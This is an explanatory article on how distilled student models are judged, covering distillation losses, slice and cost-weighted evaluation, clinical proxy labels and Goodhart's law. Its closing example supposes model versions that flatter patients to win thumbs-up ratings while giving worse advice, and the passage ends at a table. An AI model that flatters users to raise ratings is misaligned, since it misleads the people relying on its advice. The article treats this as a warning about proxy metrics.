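# Proxy metrics and behavioural fidelity in model distillation

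## What distillation is and how its success is usually judged

Model distillation trains a machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher, that takes more computation to run. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, describes the task as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. In that definition, the error is the probability that the student and teacher label a randomly drawn input differently. A student that always gives the same labels as its teacher, including the wrong ones, therefore has an error of zero.

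Developers distil mainly to save money and time. A company can spend weeks training one very large network, but it may then have to answer millions of requests a day, or run the model on a phone. In 2006 Rich Caruana and collaborators showed that a single small model could replace a large ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and the form that most later work builds on.

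### The classical loss

A classifier computes one number, a logit, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton and colleagues divide every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose a teacher receives a photograph of a car and computes logits of 6 for "car", 2 for "truck" and −2 for "carrot":

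| Temperature | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

A photograph of a car is labelled only "car", but the teacher also gives "truck" a much higher probability than "carrot", which reflects how much more a car resembles a truck. At temperature 1, both of these probabilities are too small to have much effect on training. Raising the temperature makes them large enough for the student to learn from.

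The student's training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = -T^2\sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}} \log p_j^{\text{student}}$$

The label term is the cross-entropy with the true label, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer at temperature 1. The teacher term uses both models' probabilities at the raised temperature. Minimising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, $\sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}} \log (p_j^{\text{teacher}}/p_j^{\text{student}})$, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets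 the balance between the two terms, but papers differ on which term it multiplies. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) attaches it to the teacher term, so an $\alpha$ of 0.9 there puts most of the weight on the teacher term instead of the label term.

A student might compute 6 for "car", −2 for "truck" and 2 for "carrot". It gives "car" the same 98.2% as the teacher, so its label loss is 0.018, the same as a perfect copy's. Only the teacher term distinguishes this student, which confuses cars with carrots, from a perfect copy, which confuses them with trucks. The student's divergence from the teacher is 0.07 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 4.

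The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly steady when a developer changes the temperature, because the gradients from the softened probabilities shrink as $1/T^2$. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. The best value of $T$ during training depends on the student's size. Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for a student with 300 or more units in each layer, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. They took this to mean that a very small student does better when it ignores the teacher's least likely answers.

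Their best-known experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network had none of the large network's safeguards against overfitting. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it misread only 14 of the threes. The student had learned to recognise threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

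### Distilling language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can apply the classical loss at each position almost unchanged. The French company Mistral trained its Ministral 3 models this way, with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that using the teacher term alone gave better results than weighted mixtures of that term and the ordinary next-token loss.

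Often the developer cannot see those probabilities and gets only text from the teacher. The developer then usually collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to predict them token by token, as if a person had written them. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as teachers in this way, drawing only on the text of their public solutions and not on their weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning. Such data usually contain one answer per question and omit the alternatives that the teacher rated almost as likely.

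Besides final answers, developers train students on the teacher's reasoning, which is the working a model writes out before it answers, and on records of its actions as an agent, including which tools it called, what they returned and what it tried next. Wang (2026) points out in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that training constrains the student only on the signal it uses, so a student trained on final answers has had no practice at recovering from a failed tool call. Copying reasoning can also cause problems. Plain training on worked examples left the smallest Ministral 3 model wordy and prone to output that never ended, and Mistral had to add probability matching with another reasoning model as teacher to control this.

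All these methods can train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue. They also cite an older result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, the total error resulting from a small error rate grows with the square of the number of steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it writes itself. The teacher assigns next-token probabilities at each point in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

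On-policy methods commonly use reverse KL divergence, which is measured from student to teacher. Forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. The choice matters mainly because small students cannot match the teacher exactly. In a constructed example by Song and Zheng, the teacher's distribution has two equal peaks and the student's can have only one. Forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and the valley between them, while reverse KL makes it cover only one peak. The loss function can therefore affect which of the teacher's habits the student keeps.

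The on-policy variant that needs the least computation, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, compares the two models only on the token the student chose, which gives the correct reverse divergence on average. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes comparing them over the whole vocabulary at every position, and using more than ten teachers, each a specialist in a domain such as mathematics or coding, to train one student. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) groups MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 with DeepSeek-V4. To judge whether a student like these matches its teacher, an evaluator first has to decide which teacher covers the case being tested.

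### Quantization and pruning

Distillation is one kind of compression, which reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model. Another kind, quantization, keeps the network but stores its weights with fewer bits. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that quantization shrinks the weights of the largest model from 64 to 19.2 gigabytes. A third kind, pruning, removes the weights, sometimes whole layers, that seem to contribute least.

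Developers combine all of these methods, which makes it hard to trace a fault to one. A quantized model is the original network with rounded numbers, whereas a distilled student may have a different architecture and its own weights. A finding about one may therefore not hold for the other.

### Two recent cases and their scores

Mistral started from a model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), pruned it to 14 billion, and distilled the original into what was left. It then repeated the procedure to get models of 8 and 3 billion. Training took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. *Ministral 3* says that the 14-billion student "closely matches" its teacher, and gives fifteen scores for each model before instruction training. Five of them are:

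| Test | Teacher, 24B | Student, 14B | Student, 8B | Student, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions in many subjects) | 82.7 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

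The unweighted average of all fifteen scores is 65.8 for the teacher and 65.2 for the 14-billion-parameter student. Despite this small gap, the student is 7.7 points worse at mathematics with images and 11.8 points better at competition problems. A buyer who wants a model to read charts should therefore judge it differently from one who wants a mathematics tutor. Part of the gain on competition problems may come from the choice of teacher, since Mistral found that students scored higher when the teacher had already gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

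Apple offers a case with far more users and less published detail. MacRumors (2026), in *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, quotes the company's AI vice-president, Amar Subramanya, describing four new models as "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Two of the four run on the device. For the smaller of these, Apple reported that its own graders preferred the new model's answer on 45.6% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's answer on 23.3%. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether to replace the older model, but it doesn't measure how closely the new one follows Gemini.

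### What the score stands for

An aggregate metric is a single number that averages performance over many cases. Examples include accuracy, win rates like Apple's, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. Wang observes that distillation papers usually claim success when the student's score on one primary metric is close to the teacher's, and that they often also report size, speed or training cost.

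Such a metric is often also a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise or report in place of the outcome people want. For example, in 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser to classify short frames of sound, although users care about wrong words. Averaging ten models raised frame accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1% but lowered the word error rate only from 10.9% to 10.7%. They attributed the smaller improvement in word error rate to the mismatch between the two objectives. The distilled student reached 60.8% frame accuracy and a 10.7% word error rate. Both measures improved, but a reader who saw only the frame scores would have expected a bigger improvement in the transcripts.

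A behaviour is what a model does on a describable set of inputs, such as refusing a dangerous request or abstaining when it lacks the facts. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Stanton and colleagues distinguish fidelity from generalisation, which is how well the student predicts the correct answers on new data of the same kind.

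A student can be judged by whether it is accurate, whether it matches its teacher, and whether it does what its users need. It can do well on one of these and badly on another. A clinic, for example, might use a student to sort patients' messages and flag the urgent ones. If 2% of messages are urgent, a student that never flags anything is 98% accurate but useless to the nurses. Matching the teacher does not guarantee that a student is useful either. If the teacher misses urgent messages written in Spanish, a student with perfect fidelity misses them too.

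## What an average score hides

Suppose the clinic tests both models on 10,000 messages, of which 200 are urgent. This invented example assumes the nurses labelled every message correctly, so that it shows only the effect of averaging and not the effect of measuring the wrong outcome. The teacher misses 20 urgent messages and wrongly flags 480 others. The student misses 80 and wrongly flags 420. Each model makes 500 errors, so each is 95% accurate.

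| | Urgent messages missed | False flags | Accuracy | Urgent messages caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20 | 480 | 95% | 90% | 1,480 |
| Student | 80 | 420 | 95% | 60% | 4,420 |
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 98% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 2% | 100% | 9,800 |

The last column adds 1 for each false flag and 50 for each missed urgent message. The student's total is three times the teacher's, although their accuracy is the same. Flagging nothing is the most accurate policy, but it has the highest total.

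Wang calls the inference from equal scores to equal capabilities the "retention assumption" and points out that it is not logically justified. It can fail for several reasons, each of which needs a different check.

### Rare cases carry little weight

A slice is a subset of cases that an evaluator scores separately. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the slices, each weighted by its share of the test. In the clinic, where 2% of messages are urgent, this gives

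$$\text{teacher: } 0.02 \times 90\% + 0.98 \times 95.1\% = 95\%$$

$$\text{student: } 0.02 \times 60\% + 0.98 \times 95.7\% = 95\%$$

The student's 30-point drop in accuracy on urgent messages lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. A rise of 0.6 points on the other messages is enough to cancel that. Even failing on every urgent message would lower overall accuracy by at most 2 points.

The clinic knows which messages are urgent, but sometimes nobody has labelled the slice on which a model fails. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and called it hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. They tried three ways to find such slices: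 a specialist defines them in advance and labels the test cases, a specialist looks for a pattern in the model's errors, or a clustering algorithm proposes groups for a specialist to inspect.

Labelling subgroups in advance revealed weaknesses in a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle.

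The researchers tested how well a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and which can kill if untreated. A radiologist looking through the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and measured the AUC for each group. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

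Clustering gave mixed results. On the chest X-rays it separated a high-error group, in which 17% of cases had drains, from a low-error group, in which 84% did. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays it found no useful division. The network for that collection was weak on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91 overall, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter to patients because the disease is rarely a significant finding. Someone who knows the field therefore still has to judge whether a weak slice matters. These were ordinary networks, not distilled students, but an average score weights cases the same way for any model.

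Later work has mostly shown how hard it is to find the right slices. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the attributes developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) attributes some of these failures to properties of the image signal, which clinical records omit. It also identifies a problem with clustering, which usually uses a network's internal features. Training pushes a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image, so the features may hold little trace of the variation that causes the errors.

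Slices also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of mammograms, found that a network was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. A clinic that found its student weak on messages in Spanish would need to adjust for such overlaps too, since those messages might also be shorter or come from older patients.

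### The hidden slice can be most of the data

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that an average can mislead even about most cases. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth, from a different hospital system. Models that were more accurate on data like their training data were usually more accurate at the new hospital too, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for test images on which this relationship reversed, and found 55,000, or 77% of the test set, on which the correlation was −0.60. The models that were more accurate on familiar data did so much better on the remaining 23% that their overall accuracy was still usually higher.

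A search through 71,433 images for a bad subset will probably find one. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

The result is of limited use to developers, partly because such subsets vary greatly in size. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest covered only 6% of the test images. The chest X-ray subset is also hard to describe in words. A category of abnormality in the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of it, compared with 61% of the whole test set, a difference too small to be much use to a hospital deciding which patients to exclude.

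### Errors of unequal cost count equally

To weigh errors by their consequences, an evaluator can calculate the expected cost per case:

$$\text{expected cost} = c_{\text{miss}}\,\frac{\text{misses}}{n} + c_{\text{flag}}\,\frac{\text{false flags}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{flag}}$ are the costs of the two kinds of error. With $c_{\text{miss}} = 50$ and $c_{\text{flag}} = 1$, the expected cost per message is 0.148 for the teacher and 0.442 for the student.

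Of these two models, the teacher is better as long as the nurses agree that a miss is worse than a false flag, even if nobody knows whether it is really 50 times as bad. If a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false flag, the total harm from the teacher's errors is $20r + 480$ and from the student's is $80r + 420$. These totals are equal when $r = 1$, and the teacher's is lower whenever $r$ is greater than 1.

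Other comparisons depend on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Suppose a third model misses no urgent messages but wrongly flags 2,000 others. It is only 80% accurate, but it does less harm overall than the student once a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false flag, and less than the teacher once a miss is more than 76 times as bad. A developer who required at least 90% accuracy would rule it out.

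Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the general relationship. They set the cost of a false flag at $c$ and the cost of a miss at $1-c$, and call the resulting expected cost the regret, $R$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2R \quad \text{when } c = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Choosing a yes-or-no classifier by its accuracy means treating false positives and false negatives as equally harmful. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for these classifiers at two of them, a general machine-learning conference and one on fairness and accountability, where more than half of the papers used it. At the third, on health, AUC was more common.

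### Decisions depend on a threshold

Many classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to act on. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, derives this threshold from how harmful each kind of error is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would carry out at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor should recommend a biopsy when the risk of such a cancer is at least 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

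The method then calculates the net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* writes in terms of counts:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The odds $p_t/(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the threshold probability, convert false positives into the same unit as true positives. In the clinic these odds are 1 to 50, so $p_t$ is 1/51, or about 2%. A threshold of 50%, a common default, would be far too high here.

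$$\text{teacher: } \frac{180}{10{,}000} - \frac{480}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.0170$$

$$\text{student: } \frac{120}{10{,}000} - \frac{420}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.0112$$

The teacher has the same net benefit as a model that found 170 urgent messages in 10,000 and raised no false flags, and the student has the same net benefit as one that found 112. On this scale, flagging every message scores 4 and flagging none scores 0. At a single set of costs, net benefit ranks models in the same order as expected cost does. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose, and includes flagging everything and flagging nothing for comparison.

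That comparison can change the impression that accuracy gives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 performance measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold that doctors often use, the model selected 414 of the women with malignant tumours for advanced surgery, along with 164 women whose tumours were benign. Its accuracy was 79%, against 49% for a policy of advanced surgery for everyone, but its net benefit was 0.44, against 0.43 for that policy. At this threshold, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women advanced surgery that they didn't need, without missing any more cancers. That is a useful improvement, but a smaller one than the rise in accuracy from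 49% to 79% suggests.

ADNEX also underestimated the risk for this group, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, the model detected more of the cancers, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly. The correction moved more women above the threshold, including many with benign tumours, and accuracy gives each of these false positives the same weight as a missed cancer.

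AUC misses a different kind of error, because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk of prostate cancer by 10. The ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. A student model can cause this kind of harm even if it preserves its teacher's ranking exactly.

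If the clinic's student misses urgent messages because its threshold is too high, the clinic can easily fix this by lowering the threshold. Catching another 60 urgent messages would save 3,000 units of cost, so the change would reduce the total cost as long as it added fewer than 3,000 false flags. If the student has ranked those 60 messages among the routine ones, no threshold will catch them without adding too many false flags.

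### Or on the top of a queue

Sometimes the nurses only have time to read the first $k$ messages in the queue, so the ranking needs to put as many urgent ones as possible among them. AUC doesn't measure this because it averages over the whole ranking. Suppose ranking A puts 100 of the 200 urgent messages at the top and spreads the other 100 evenly through the rest of the queue, while ranking B spreads all 200 evenly through the first 5,100 places. Both have an AUC of 0.75.

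| Messages the nurses can read | Urgent messages found with ranking A | Urgent messages found with ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | about 4 |
| 5,100 | about 150 | 200 |

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue from experience in government projects that the results that matter are those within the top $k$, because resources are always finite. But Flores and colleagues think researchers rely too much on ranking metrics, because most real decisions are independent of one another and the uncertain part is the threshold. They disagree partly because they have different institutions in mind, and it is easy to find out which view fits a particular clinic. If the nurses stay until they have read every flagged message, expected cost or net benefit is the right measure. If they stop before finishing the queue, the right measure is the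 number of urgent messages in the part they reach.

When the threshold itself is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They explain that it equals the average regret over every possible cost ratio, if the user always picks the best threshold for the costs. Earlier critics objected that this average includes ratios no doctor would accept. The 2025 paper addresses this with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%.

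### Many different models reach the same score

The same training procedure can also produce many models with the same score but different behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure underspecified, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of these models the developer gets.

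One example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the growth rate of infections depends on how fast the disease spreads minus how fast people recover. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts, so many pairs of spread and recovery rates fit the counts equally well. Yet two of these pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

The researchers looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ImageNet, a standard test of photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but two copies gave different answers on 16% of the images on average. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the figure was 51%. On badly pixelated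 photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The differences can involve behaviour that people care about. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the usual test. The team then had each version compare sentences such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", to see whether its judgements followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation between the judgements and the actual shares ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, and it had little to do with the test score.

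In another experiment, the team trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. They then changed the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seed each reversed many decisions in response, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

D'Amour and colleagues relate their results to earlier work on predictive multiplicity, in which several equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same person. The clinic's teacher and student each make 500 errors, so they could disagree on as few as 120 messages or as many as 1,000. Accuracy would be 95% in either case, so finding these answer flips requires comparing the two models message by message.

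None of these models was a distilled student, and matching a teacher's probabilities gives a student more guidance than labels do. Until a developer has measured how much that narrows the range of possible students, a test of one student is evidence about that student only. A developer who trains the student again with a new seed would need to repeat the behavioural tests, even if the score is the same.

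### When an average is enough

A developer can calculate average accuracy from existing labels, compare it with published results and follow it over dozens of training runs. Slice scores need extra labels, and rare slices need a lot of them. The clinic's nurses had to read 10,000 messages to collect 200 urgent ones by random sampling.

An average is also less noisy than the score on a single slice. With 10,000 messages, the margin of error on 95% accuracy is about 0.4 points either way. On the 200 urgent messages, the margin on the student's 60% is about 7 points. If only 20 of those messages were in Spanish, the margin on the same rate would be about 21 points, and the clinic could not tell a serious weakness from bad luck. A developer who tests 20 slices at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, even if the student has no weak slices.

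D'Amour and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained 10 versions of a model that classifies skin conditions. The versions seemed to differ more in their accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. To test whether this was due to chance, they shuffled the skin-type labels at random and measured how much variation remained. Chance could explain the variation for one type, with 437 images, but probably not for another, with 798. A third type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable answer.

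Model rankings based on an average also often hold when the data change. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) examined this for candidate models. On tasks that involve predicting molecular properties, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, high enough to be useful. On two other tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so a developer choosing by the original ranking would have done about as well by picking at random.

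Flores and colleagues accept accuracy as meaningful when the two kinds of error do about the same harm, the mix of cases is stable and the people affected agree on the trade-off, but they think these conditions rarely hold. De Unánue and Sobrino allow that one metric can suffice for an offline benchmark with unlimited resources and a single kind of user. Some everyday uses come close enough to these conditions. If a shop distils a model to tag product photographs by colour, a wrong tag wastes a few seconds of a customer's time, whichever colour it is. Testing thirty slices would probably cost the shop more than the errors do.

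The condition that the mix of cases stays stable is easy to overlook. The clinic's two models tie at 95% only because 2% of its messages are urgent. If that share rose to 6% during a flu epidemic and each model's error rates on urgent and non-urgent messages stayed the same, the teacher would score 94.8% and the student 93.6%.

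## Testing whether a metric predicts the outcome people want

The clinic's counts of missed messages were reliable only because the nurses had labelled every message correctly. Suppose the clinic instead labels a message as urgent if a nurse phoned the patient back the same day. If nurses who can't read Spanish phone fewer Spanish-speaking patients, this rule will label some of those patients' emergencies as routine. A student that ignores these emergencies can then get a perfect score, both overall and on the Spanish slice. Slicing can't expose the error because every slice uses the same labels, so the clinic has to compare the labels with what happened to the patients.

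### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to the capabilities of language models and describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

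Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on competition mathematics but did worse on mathematics with images. The second test also requires a model to read charts and diagrams, so the student may have lost that skill rather than skill in mathematics. A developer who reported either result as "mathematical ability" would mislead buyers, although one pair of models isn't enough to establish how well the two tests agree in general.

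*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists further kinds of validity. A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the construct, ecological validity if it resembles real use, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. Someone deciding whether to deploy a student model needs predictive validity most, but it is hard to establish because it requires data from actual use.

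Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

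Some of Bean and colleagues' advice applies to distillation. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a fixed format, such as JSON, which can be difficult for a model. If a student's reasoning score falls, the developer should test its formatting separately, because a student that reasons as well as its teacher but misplaces a bracket needs a different fix from one that reasons worse. They also warn against assuming that convenient questions represent the rest. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so its results may not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

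### When the label is a stand-in

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers treat as the right answer because their data don't include the outcome they care about. A well-known example comes from American health systems, which use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one that predicted each patient's health costs as a stand-in for illness. Sicker patients cost more on average, but because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

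Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) describe a dataset of about 100,000 risk scores, each for one patient in one year, with records of what happened to the patients. This let the researchers compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically selected for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

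*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. Comparing its accuracy for the two groups would therefore not have revealed the problem. The researchers found the bias because they had a separate measure of health.

The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. However, the University of California, Los Angeles has registered a trial, *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, of a model that selects patients for a similar programme by predicted cost. That programme aims to reduce the use of care, so cost is closer to its goal than to the goal of finding the sickest patients.

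The choice of label also mattered for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients outside the developer's data. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUC of 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was correct in 12% of its alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several such validations.

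*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why the model had performed better in Epic's own tests. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often prescribe these because they already suspect an infection. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with nonclinical labels instead of clinical criteria for sepsis.

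Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using clinical criteria. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

That is a clear improvement, but these figures count a patient as caught if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. A nurse who receives an alert may want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold predicted that correctly. The analysis also left out sepsis cases that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, which were 30% of all cases at the University of Michigan. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were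 using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### What happens when a metric becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 versions of a student model that answers patients' questions. The developer wants correct advice and uses the share of answers that patients rate with a thumbs-up as a proxy. In 90 versions, that share exactly matches the share of answers that are correct. The other ten flatter patients, who like the answers but often get bad advice.

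| Number of versions | Correct advice | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 65% | 65% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 (flattering) | 60% | 90% |

Across all 100 versions, the correlation between thumbs-up ratings and correct advice is 0.76, which most developers would consider good. The value of the proxy depends on how hard the developer selects on it:

| How the developer chooses a version | Average correct advice |
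|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 64.5% |
| At random from the 40 with the best ratings | 75% |
| At random from the 10 with the best ratings | 60% |

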